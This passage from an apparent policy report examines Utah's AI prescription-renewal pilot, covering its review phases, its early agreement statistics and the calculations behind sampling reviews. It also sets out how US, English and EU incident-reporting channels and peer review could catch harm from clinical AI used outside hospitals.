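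Civil liability was unclear too. The office objected in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either insure against malpractice involving AI or set aside money to cover it.

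### What the AI can renew

The agreement lists about 190 drugs, most of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The last exclusion is less strict than its wording suggests. The list includes furosemide (a diuretic widely used in heart failure), metformin (for diabetes) and levothyroxine (for an underactive thyroid). Physicians ordinarily order periodic blood tests for people who take any of these drugs.

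The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. The woman with heart failure could therefore use it to renew her diuretic but not to double the dose.

A renewal begins with an identity check. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. Next, the software queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.

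The AI then asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses, allergies or changes to other medicines. It also asks about any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends renewal. Otherwise it escalates the case. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point.

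The main weakness is that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not their latest kidney test or a cardiologist's letter telling them to stop one of the drugs. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record, but decided that the company should instead recommend either this or a free telehealth appointment, and record why any patient refuses both. Requiring the record would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate the office cites.

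The office also argued that ordinary renewals often involve little more information. Covering physicians approve requests from a queue, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. The comparison is fair, but an emergency refill covers a short gap, while Doctronic could renew the same drug for 90 days. The office acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term illness.

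### The three phases

| Phase | Patients, as first agreed | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse the escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year. The agreement requires physicians to review every case in phase two, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that phase as a 10% sample.

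Moving from phase one to phase two makes the biggest difference to an individual patient. In phase one, a physician can stop a bad renewal before anyone dispenses it. In phase two, a quick reviewer might still contact the pharmacy before the patient picks up the medication. In phase three, a monthly review of a 30-day renewal may come after the patient has taken every tablet, in which case it can protect only later patients.

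The office has since tightened the first step. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions, rather than 250 across all groups, before it can move to phase two, and the office must approve the move. This is an improvement because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy tablets would not show that the AI handles blood thinners safely. However, the agreement requires Doctronic to report measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI without setting a required threshold for any of them.

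Phase one is the only phase that the state or the company has described as in force. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after the partnership began. The *Frequently Asked Questions*, which already cover pilots that started in October 2026, record no move to phase two. They give October 2026 as the end of Doctronic's term and mention no extension, which would need a new decision by the office.

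### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%.

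Reports also give a figure of 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, this is the share of recommended renewals in which at least one of two physicians thought that the AI had gathered enough information to justify renewal. The second physician reviewed every case in which the first had asked for more information, and no others, so the second review could raise the 91% figure but not lower it.

Out of every 100 requests, the results work out roughly as follows.

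| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second did not | 4 |
| Renew | Neither was satisfied | 2 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Escalation overly cautious | 9 |

The choice of measure could decide whether a pilot advances. In a newer group of Utah pilots, in which AI proposes new treatments, physicians must agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases before the state will consider reducing physician review. Doctronic isn't subject to that rule, but if it were, it would fail on the first measure and pass on the second.

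The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, interprets the same data favourably, stating that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The published percentages can't confirm this because second reviewers saw only disputed cases. To measure how often physicians ordinarily disagree, the company would have to give two of them the same random set of renewals.

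Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither report gives the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, about 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the true rate behind the 91% could be from about 87% to 95%. The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which sells the product. The agreement also doesn't require them to reach a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, so automation bias could have made them agree with it more often.

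In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update at about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users.

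According to the slides, the state has also started an independent evaluation to check the data that Doctronic reports. Neither the slides nor the later *Frequently Asked Questions* gives any findings.

There is also little evidence of benefit so far. The office argues that faster renewals could prevent harm from missed doses, particularly in rural areas, but it has left most measurement of this until the later phases. Nobody in the pilot has measured how often busy human practices renew drugs they should have stopped, so there is no comparison with ordinary care.

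### The medical board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members said they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision and that someone should check for side effects, new drug interactions and signs that the dose needs changing. Without these checks, they said, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years. They also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review such proposals before launch.

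The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the state could change or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. Officials also complained that the board had written its letter, which 11 of its 14 members signed, outside a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board unanimously ratified the letter at its next public meeting, on 21 May. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, had also written in support of suspension.

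The state's reply defends phase one well, but the board's objection applies mainly to phases two and three. However, the board described how physicians should handle renewals, and the office is probably right that many renewals get much less attention. A fair test would compare the AI with both that standard and current practice.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, made a more detailed case in June. It argued that a high rate of agreement doesn't establish safety, because that rate doesn't show whether the system misses important problems or works worse for some groups of patients. Someone may notice during a renewal request that an illness is getting worse. The college also warned about automation bias and unclear liability, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent, peer-reviewed evidence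 supports them.

Relations between the board and the office have since improved. They set up a joint working group, and the office now sends new proposals to it before approval. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that, at the June meeting, representatives of the national federation of medical boards said its guidance treats AI as an aid to clinicians and doesn't yet cover autonomous use.

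Utah has approved three more pilots that could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state announced outside evaluators with them (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The acne system is allowed to start new treatments, so two independent physicians must approve each of its prescriptions in the first stage. A severe adverse event also returns it to full physician review, a safeguard that Doctronic's original agreement doesn't contain.

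### How many reviews it takes to find a harmful decision

Suppose that a share *p* of the AI's renewals is harmful and that physicians review *n* of them at random. Each renewal has a chance of 1 − *p* of being harmless, so the chance that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one harmful renewal is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This assumes the reviewer recognises every harmful renewal. If the reviewer misses half, *p*/2 replaces *p*. The next table shows both cases when 1 in 1,000 renewals is harmful.

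| Renewals reviewed | Chance of finding one, perfect reviewer | Chance if the reviewer misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 22% | 12% |
| 300 | 26% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

A reviewer who misses half of harmful renewals would need to check about 6,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The first row matches the original size of phase one, if each patient renews one drug. At this rate of harm, even perfect reviewers would probably have seen no harmful renewals in phase one.

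If reviewers find no harmful renewals in *n* reviews, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, as it was for the test calls earlier. This comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05. After 250 clean reviews, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 12 harmful renewals in every 1,000. After 1,000 clean reviews, it could be as high as 0.3%. If reviewers miss half of the harmful renewals, these limits double.

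The new rule for each group of medicines increases the evidence on safety. Doctronic's list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, including blood thinners. If the rule uses those classes, the pilot would have to fill at least 2,250 prescriptions before all of them could advance. If no harm occurred, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be about 0.13% for the whole list but still 1.2% for blood thinners, which is high for drugs that can cause fatal bleeding.

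Phase three is slower still at finding rare harm. With a 5% sample, each harmful renewal has a 95% chance of not being reviewed. Patients would receive about 58 harmful renewals before physicians had a 95% chance of reviewing at least one, or about 28 with a 10% sample. These figures depend only on the share of renewals that physicians review, not on how rare the harm is or how many renewals the company handles. If reviewers fail to recognize half of the harmful renewals they see, the figures roughly double.

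Small samples are much better at detecting common problems than rare ones. If physicians normally question 9% of recommended renewals and that rises to 15% after a software update, a monthly sample of 200 would probably show the change. Phase three could therefore work well for detecting a general decline in the system's performance, but it would be a poor way to find the one renewal in 1,000 that puts someone in hospital.

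Updates to the system also weaken the evidence from earlier phases. Under the agreement, Doctronic advances after a set number of cases, but it is also expected to keep improving the system. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases that physicians thought it had escalated too cautiously. The 250 reviewed renewals would then come from an older, more cautious version. The state says that it welcomes overcaution and isn't rushing to reduce it. It could also return a group of medicines to phase one whenever the company changes how readily the AI approves their renewal.

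### Random samples and targeted review

Physicians can find more harm in the same number of reviews by focusing on the renewals most likely to be harmful. In a made-up example, the AI issues 2,000 renewals a month, of which two are harmful on average. Of the 2,000, 200 are high-risk, perhaps because the patient takes a blood thinner or recently left hospital, and these include 80% of the harmful renewals on average. The example assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

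| 200 reviews a month | Harmful renewals found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all renewals | 0.2 | 18% |
| All high-risk renewals | 1.6 | 80% |
| 160 high-risk and 40 others | 1.3 | 73% |

Targeting finds eight times as much harm as random sampling in this example, but only because the risk rule is good. If the high-risk group contained just 10% of the harm, targeting would do no better than random sampling, and the company wouldn't know because nobody would be reviewing the other 1,800 cases. The mixed approach finds slightly less harm than targeting but gives the company some chance of learning that its rule is wrong. A random sample is also the simplest way to estimate the AI's overall error rate. A targeted sample overstates that rate unless someone adjusts for how the company chose the cases.

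Doctronic already has one form of targeted review, in which the AI escalates cases it flags as concerning. This can't catch cases in which the AI is wrongly confident. Fixed rules are safer for those cases, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed several in May, after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about particular drugs.

Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, came off the list. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, newly started painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients on these three drugs would get only 30 days' supply at first and see a physician at about 90 days, then twice a year. People on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at 60 days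 and then every quarter. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the company would need a recent blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal.

Some of these rules call for a blood test or an appointment, which brings in information that the AI never had and that a review of transcripts cannot supply. If a patient forgets to mention black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, the transcript looks normal, and a physician who reads it will approve the renewal. In the formula, the reviewer's chance of spotting that kind of harm is close to zero, so even 3,000 reviews would find almost none of it.

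Furosemide carries some of the same risks as chlorthalidone and remains on the list, but the proposal doesn't include a similar rule for it. If the woman with heart failure renewed furosemide for 90 days while her kidneys were failing, she might feel well enough to answer every question reassuringly. A blood test before the renewal would be much more likely to protect her than a 5% chance that a physician would read her answers afterwards.

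## Reporting incidents that happen outside a hospital

If renewed furosemide harmed the woman's kidneys, Doctronic would learn of it only if someone connected her illness with the renewal and told the company. Incident reporting is supposed to make that connection. Even hospitals miss much of the harm to their patients, and fewer people are present to notice it at home or in an ambulance.

### From a fall to a lesson

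Suppose again that the woman is receiving hospital care at home and nobody mentions the coat. She takes a double dose of her diuretic and falls that night. Other programmes can learn from her fall only if someone realises that her care went wrong, suspects the software and files a report, and an investigator then gets the data.

When a frail 78-year-old falls, her daughter notices the fall but has no obvious reason to suspect a mistake. On a ward, staff sometimes catch a fault before it hurts anyone. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025), a newsletter from Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, describes a nurse who realised one Sunday night that her pager wasn't receiving heart alarms. She sent test pages to her colleagues, found that none of their pagers worked, and posted a nurse at the central monitor. The outage covered the whole hospital, and no other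 unit had noticed. A paramedic working alone in a patient's home can't check his equipment against a colleague's.

The emergency doctor who treats the fall has no reason to suspect software unless someone mentions it. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, write that patients mostly can't see the AI that health systems use, so they are unlikely to report it. According to the Pennsylvania newsletter, staff can also use an AI-enabled device without realising it, and a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may not discover the error until much later.

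Filing a report is also awkward because the ambulance agency and the hospital have separate forms, and the two people who know most about the morning's decision would be reporting themselves.

The investigator then needs the readings, the software's proposal and the version that produced it, which the vendor may hold. Sometimes the vendor lacks facts. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) quotes reports from DarioHealth, which makes a home glucose monitor. In one, the user "refused to troubleshoot" with the company. In another, the company tried several times to reach the user and got no reply.

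Some incidents are lost at each step of reporting, and these losses compound. The example below uses invented percentages and starts with 100 incidents a year in which the same software contributed to harm.

| Step | Share that pass this step | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone realises that care went wrong | 60% | 60 |
| Someone suspects the software | 25% | 15 |
| Someone files a report | 40% | 6 |
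| An investigator obtains the data | 50% | 3 |

If 50 programmes use the software, together they produce three usable reports a year, or one per programme about every 17 years. If adding a question about AI to the form raised the rate of suspicion from 25% to 75%, the total would triple to nine a year. Perfect record-keeping by the vendor could at most double it to six.

### US channels and who must use them

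| Channel | Who reports | Is it compulsory? | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own system | Staff, and contractors if they have access | Medicare requires hospitals to track events | Harm and near misses |
| Patient Safety Organization (PSO) | Health care providers | No | Harm, near misses and unsafe conditions |
| Joint Commission's sentinel-event process | Organisations it accredits | They must analyse the event, but need not report it | Death, permanent harm or severe harm |
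| FDA device reporting | Manufacturers, importers and certain care providers | Yes | Death and serious injury, plus some malfunctions for manufacturers and importers |

Ambulance services and home-care groups have reporting duties to the FDA that their managers could easily overlook. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) places these duties on "device user facilities", a term that covers hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment facilities. Outpatient treatment facilities explicitly include ambulance providers, rescue services and home health care groups. A hospital must report an event wherever it provided the care, so its duty extends to hospital-at-home care. The rule exempts physicians' offices, and a telehealth company that mainly examines and treats people by video might argue that it is one.

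A facility has 10 working days to report after its clinicians learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It reports deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, but serious injuries only to the manufacturer, if it knows who that is. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA. "Contributed" includes user error, so the hospital couldn't dismiss the fall by saying that someone weighed the patient incorrectly.

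Whether the hospital has to report depends more on how serious the injury is. If she broke her hip and needed surgery to prevent permanent damage, the hospital would have to report, provided that the dosing software is legally a device. It wouldn't have to report a bruise, or a case where the paramedic noticed the coat in time. Manufacturers must report malfunctions that would probably cause serious harm if they happened again, but software that correctly processed a misleading weight may not have malfunctioned.

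The facility can also decide that the device played no part, if a person qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably reach that conclusion. It must keep its reasoning on file for two years, and the FDA can inspect it.

Patient safety organizations (PSOs) can accept reports of near misses. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, the analysis that a provider prepares for a PSO becomes "patient safety work product", which is confidential and generally can't be used in court. The patient's ordinary medical record doesn't gain this protection, and reporting to a PSO doesn't replace a required report to the FDA. ECRI's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act* (2014) lists home health agencies and medical practices among the eligible providers. According to *Patient Safety Organizations Program*, from AHRQ, the federal agency that lists PSOs, PSOs can work wherever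 licensed professionals deliver care. A company that only sells software isn't a provider, so it ordinarily can't claim the privilege for its own investigation.

This protection matters more to an ambulance agency than to most hospitals. An older article from the trade site EMS1 reported that almost half of the states gave ambulance services no legal protection for peer review. It also reported that two of the 84 PSOs at the time focused on emergency medical services.

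Medicare's rules are also weaker for ambulances than for hospitals. In CMS's *Air Ambulance Quality and Patient Safety Advisory Committee Report to Congress*, the committee asked Congress to let CMS set conditions of participation for air ambulances, like those that require hospitals to track errors. Until then, reporting depends largely on the service. Orange Cross Ambulance, for example, has its own *Red Flag System* for reporting serious events and near misses. Its definition of a near miss mostly concerns danger to staff, vehicles and equipment, but the final clause is broad enough to cover a wrong dose that a paramedic caught.

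Ambulance staff who don't want to tell their employer about an incident can report it anonymously on a national website, the EMS Voluntary Event Notification Tool (E.V.E.N.T.). The Virginia Department of Health's *Reporting Line of Duty Injury, Exposures, or Deaths* explains that E.V.E.N.T. accepts reports of near misses, deaths on duty and violence against staff, and doesn't share individual responses. *Resources For EMS Professionals*, from the National Registry of Emergency Medical Technicians (NREMT), compares it to a system through which pilots report near misses. Anonymity should encourage frightened witnesses to come forward, but it also means an investigator can't contact the paramedic for missing details, such as the software version.

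ECRI, a non-profit that tests medical technology and also runs a PSO, is a middle option. It has taken confidential reports of device problems since 1972 and recently began accepting reports of AI errors and near misses. Its engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, providers and regulators if others are at risk. Of the US channels, ECRI is probably the best place outside the hospital to report the coat incident, because it accepts near misses and doesn't ask whether the software is legally a device.

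### When the software is not a regulated device

The FDA's rule applies to the woman's fall only if the software counts as a medical device, and the paramedic and physician are unlikely to have read the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that advises clinicians is not a medical device. To be excluded, the software must use ordinary medical information and not analyse images, signals or patterns such as a heart tracing. It must support a clinician's judgement rather than direct it, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

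The dosing program is a borderline case. One weight and one blood pressure reading are ordinary information, but the FDA treats repeated measurements as a possible pattern, and the program compares each day's weight with the previous day's. It also gives a single instruction, "double the dose", which the FDA would normally regard as directing treatment. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules where only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. The exemption doesn't apply to urgent decisions, because a clinician has no time to check the reasoning.

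Alerts are easier to classify. Software is a device if it detects a life-threatening condition and sounds an alarm, or if it predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. One vendor could therefore sell a monitoring alert that is a device and a dosing tool that is not, both on the same tablet. A serious injury would trigger a report to the FDA if the alert contributed to it, but might not if the dosing tool did.

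A hospital must still track errors involving software that is exempt from the definition of a medical device, and reports of those errors to a patient safety organization (PSO) are still protected. But the hospital doesn't have to report them to the manufacturer or the FDA, so it needs a contract that requires the vendor to accept reports, investigate them and warn other customers.

If someone doubles her tablets on a chatbot's advice, there are even fewer routes for reporting it. The FDA says that software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, though under other policies it doesn't actively regulate some low-risk products. A general-purpose chatbot that its maker doesn't intend for medical use may fall outside the definition. No care provider was involved when she took the advice, so nobody had a duty to report it at that point. If she went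 to hospital with a serious injury, the hospital might have to report it, but only if the chatbot was a device and staff learned about it.

She or her daughter can send the FDA a voluntary report, if they know the form exists. It would help more if emergency staff routinely asked, "Did an app or chatbot tell you to change anything?" and saved a copy of the conversation. They have good reason to ask, since ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026, according to AHCJ's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care*.

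### What the databases contain

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports to the FDA from 2010 to 2023 about a set of 823 AI devices that the agency had cleared. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes, and DarioHealth's home glucose monitor. These counts don't show that either product is dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each one, and a company that reports conscientiously will look worse than one that doesn't.

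The reports leave out much of what an investigator of care at home would need.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Without the location, nobody can use these reports to compare how a device performs in homes and in hospitals. The categories also fit AI badly. A report must describe a malfunction, an injury or a death, but if a program works as designed and is less accurate in older patients, the problem doesn't obviously count as any of these until it hurts someone. Both reports of deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and in both the caller or the company indicated that the device wasn't to blame.

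A device with few incident reports may still have problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found nothing for 826 of them, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of the 43 devices recalled in total. Ren and colleagues matched devices by name and may have missed some reports. About three-quarters of the devices were for radiology, which makes the study a weak guide to home monitors. Still, if a hospital searches the database for its dosing software and finds nothing, that is very little evidence that the software is free of problems.

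The most common type of problem reported for the recalled devices was that people used them in ways the manufacturer did not expect. Weighing someone in a coat is this type of problem.

People seldom report near misses to the FDA. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices. Of these reports, 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. Joyce and colleagues note that near misses are often more common than harm, so the FDA's database probably captures a much smaller share of near misses than of harmful incidents.

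Hospital databases have a similar gap. The Patient Safety Authority searched Pennsylvania's state system, which takes reports from hospitals and a few other types of facility, and found very few reports that named AI as a cause. More often, AI had caught something that staff missed, such as an abnormality on a scan. In one report that did name AI as a cause, a new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were slow to spot an urgent finding. The same thing could just as easily happen to a nurse monitoring 40 patients at home.

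People who look for AI errors directly seem to find more. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a safety research centre at the MedStar Health system, calls the number of errors and potential safety issues with new AI technologies "staggering". ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety or risk. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision. Even in this group, another 35% weren't sure whether they had seen such an output. The sample is small, and people with something to report may have been more likely to respond.

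Comparable figures for ambulances, home care and telemedicine are scarce. For home care, there is little evidence beyond the finding that the Dutch nurses tend to settle problems within their own team. E.V.E.N.T. can't provide comparable figures because nobody knows how many events its anonymous users chose not to report.

### Adding AI to the reports that staff already file

The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance on responsible AI recommends voluntary, "blinded" reporting, in which an organisation sends details of an AI event to an independent body that can share the lessons without naming the organisation or the patient. It advises using existing reporting systems where they are adequate instead of building new ones. Staff should record AI events in the usual incident system. The organisation can then send de-identified details to a patient safety organisation (PSO), and also use the FDA's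 channels if the software is a regulated device.

The guidance gives unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a major drop in performance after an update as examples of what to report. The last two are useful because staff used to reporting falls and wrong tablets might not think of them as incidents. The guidance also mentions a registry that CHAI was planning. But it is written for health care organisations in general and doesn't explain who should file a report when a hospital, an ambulance agency and a vendor were all involved in one visit.

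Removing identifying details from a report can also remove what others could learn from it. A PSO needs to know that the woman was at home and which version of the software proposed the dose, but it doesn't need her name or the hospital's. Even without those names, if a state has only a few programmes, a local reader may be able to guess the hospital from "hospital at home, heart failure, fall".

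Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its existing safety report, according to Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works there. A clinician who specialises in AI, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the usual review of flagged reports. They record the cause, the severity and any harm averted, and dashboards track the trends.

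A flag that the reporter sets works only if the reporter knows that AI was involved, which was the weakest step in the invented example. The hospital could instead flag reports automatically for any patient whose care included an AI tool in the past week. Reviewers would have to discard many irrelevant reports, but they would see the report of a fall by a woman whose diuretic dose came from software, even if the person who filed it didn't know that.

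### A usable report of the fall

The Patient Safety Authority asks staff to write "AI" in the report, name the software, and describe the context, contributing factors and outcome. Someone investigating the woman's fall would need more information than this.

| Item | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|
| Software | Product, version, date of last update, dose limits in force |
| Inputs | Weight up 1.5 kg, with pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level, times and any missing readings |
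| How staff took the readings | Patient stood on her own scale in a coat and shoes |
| Output | A copy of the screen showing the proposal to double the dose, with any warning |
| What clinicians did | Physician saw the proposal first, then approved it by video; paramedic raised no objection |
| Connection | Video and data links working; no delayed readings |
| Outcome | Fell that night; injuries, blood pressure and kidney tests on arrival at hospital |
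| Place and reporter | Patient's home, third day of hospital care; reporter's role and a way to reach them |

A paramedic on a doorstep can't supply most of this information and shouldn't have to. The software could attach its version, inputs, output and connection status when someone presses a report button. The paramedic would then add only the coat, which no log records, and his own part in the decision. A relative would need only one telephone number and a few plain questions to start a report.

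These details let the investigator test competing explanations. The vendor can rerun the same version with 1.5 kilograms subtracted from the weight. If the program proposes her usual dose, the false reading explains the error, and the remedy might be a prompt to remove heavy clothing. If it still proposes doubling the dose, something else is wrong, and other patients may be at risk. The test is impossible if the vendor has deleted the old version. A contract could require the vendor to keep versions and logs for at least two years, the same period for which the FDA requires facilities to keep their files.

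If the paramedic had noticed the coat and the dose had stayed the same, the near miss would deserve the same report with a different ending. Near-miss reports are often easier to complete because the witness is unhurt and remembers what happened that morning.

### England and the European Union

In England, NHS hospitals, ambulance services and community teams all record harm and near misses in one national system, the Learn from Patient Safety Events service. The hospital's account of the woman's dose and the ambulance crew's account of her fall would therefore reach the same database, but someone would still have to link them and consider whether the software contributed. Patients and relatives can report problems with medical devices, including software, to the national regulator's Yellow Card scheme.

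In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone may have died as a result. For AI that is a regulated medical device, the Act limits this duty to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. Manufacturers must instead report harm to a patient's health under the EU's medical device rules. The full duty would therefore matter more for software that ranks emergency calls, which the Act classes as high-risk whether or not it is a medical device.

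Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty starts in August 2026 for emergency-call software and August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so buyers need to confirm which date applies to a product before relying on the duty.

More incident reports won't help much if the ones about AI are hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search of several regulators' databases. The search required extensive manual screening because device naming systems have no codes specific to AI.

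### Confidential or public reports

The Joint Commission and CHAI prefer voluntary, confidential reports because compulsory ones could burden organisations and slow useful innovation. The better argument is that confidentiality encourages candour. A paramedic is more likely to admit that he saw the coat and stayed silent if the report goes to a PSO than if the patient's lawyer can read it. Joyce and colleagues want legislators to consider further liability protection for organisations that share what they learn about AI.

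Because reports to a PSO are confidential, a hospital choosing dosing software can't see what other hospitals have reported, and neither can a patient. A vendor could receive the same complaint from ten customers, each of which thinks it is the first to complain. Voluntary systems also receive the most reports from organisations that already take safety seriously.

Compulsory public reporting would help with that, but a legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance. The inspector general found that hospitals often failed to report events to outside authorities even when required to. Manufacturers must report to the FDA, yet Babic and colleagues found many blanks in its reports on AI. In 2026, the FDA launched a platform that publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, with device reports due to move there by the end of May. This makes reports public sooner but doesn't supply missing details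 such as location.

Reports can be made public without exposing the people who filed them. The FDA already removes patients' details before publication and, with few exceptions, may not reveal which facility filed a report. Legislators could extend that model by requiring providers and vendors to report any death or serious injury in which clinical AI may have played a part, whether or not the software counts as a medical device. Reporting near misses, such as a misread scale, could stay voluntary and confidential, since a duty to report every one would be impossible to enforce and would probably produce careless reports.

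Vendors should also have to publish how many patients each version served. Ten injuries among 1,000 patients would be alarming, while ten among a million might be fewer than unaided physicians cause. Without that number, a company that investigates every complaint will appear to sell a more dangerous product because it finds more injuries.

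## Peer review of care given outside a hospital

After an incident, peer reviewers try to determine whether the people treating the patient made a reasonable decision. An incident report can establish that the patient came to harm, but it can't settle that question. In the invented case, reviewers would ask whether the physician should have approved the double dose of diuretic and whether the paramedic should have mentioned the coat. They would also have to judge the software's proposal.

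### How hospitals choose and judge cases

A case usually reaches a hospital's peer reviewers because it matches an item on a list of reasons for review. Remaley (2025), a lawyer at a firm that advises hospital medical staffs, recommends putting this list in the hospital's written policy. The list can include patient complaints, unusual results in a clinician's performance data, and referrals from other committees, such as one that has investigated a serious incident.

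That investigation and the peer review have different purposes. After an operation on the wrong part of the body, investigators look at equipment, procedures and every kind of staff. If they find that the surgeon skipped part of the safety check, the medical staff decides what to do about the surgeon, taking earlier cases into account. The medical staff can rely on the facts the investigators gathered and still disagree with their conclusion. Remaley advises committees that disagree to record their reasons.

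Typically, a physician in the same specialty reads the record and grades the care. If the grade raises a concern, the committee asks the treating physician for an explanation before it decides. Many cases end with that explanation or a conversation between colleagues. For more serious problems, the committee may require training, have a colleague observe the physician's work, or recommend limits on privileges. Ian Donaldson advises hospitals to keep lawyers out of the early meetings because doctors speak less openly in front of them.

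### Review in ambulance and telehealth services

In an ambulance service, the medical director's team does most of the peer review, usually by comparing the crew's written report with the protocol for that type of patient. The Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Treatment Protocol Quality Improvement Fallout Data Dictionary* (2018) calls any deviation from an established standard a "fallout". For example, not recording an ECG for a patient with chest pain might be a fallout. The county expects ambulance agencies to review care together with base hospitals, whose staff advise crews by radio.

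The team may also have recordings of the emergency call and the radio consultation, and a file from the heart monitor that shows when the crew gave each shock. Ambulance reviewers can therefore have more evidence than hospital reviewers, who rarely have a recording of what a doctor and nurse said at the bedside. After the review, the medical director can give feedback, require retraining or withdraw the paramedic's permission to practise.

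Protocol checks don't flag a case in which the paramedic perfectly followed a bad protocol. The medical director probably approved that protocol and, in a small service, may also have advised the paramedic by radio, so a reviewer from another agency would be more independent.

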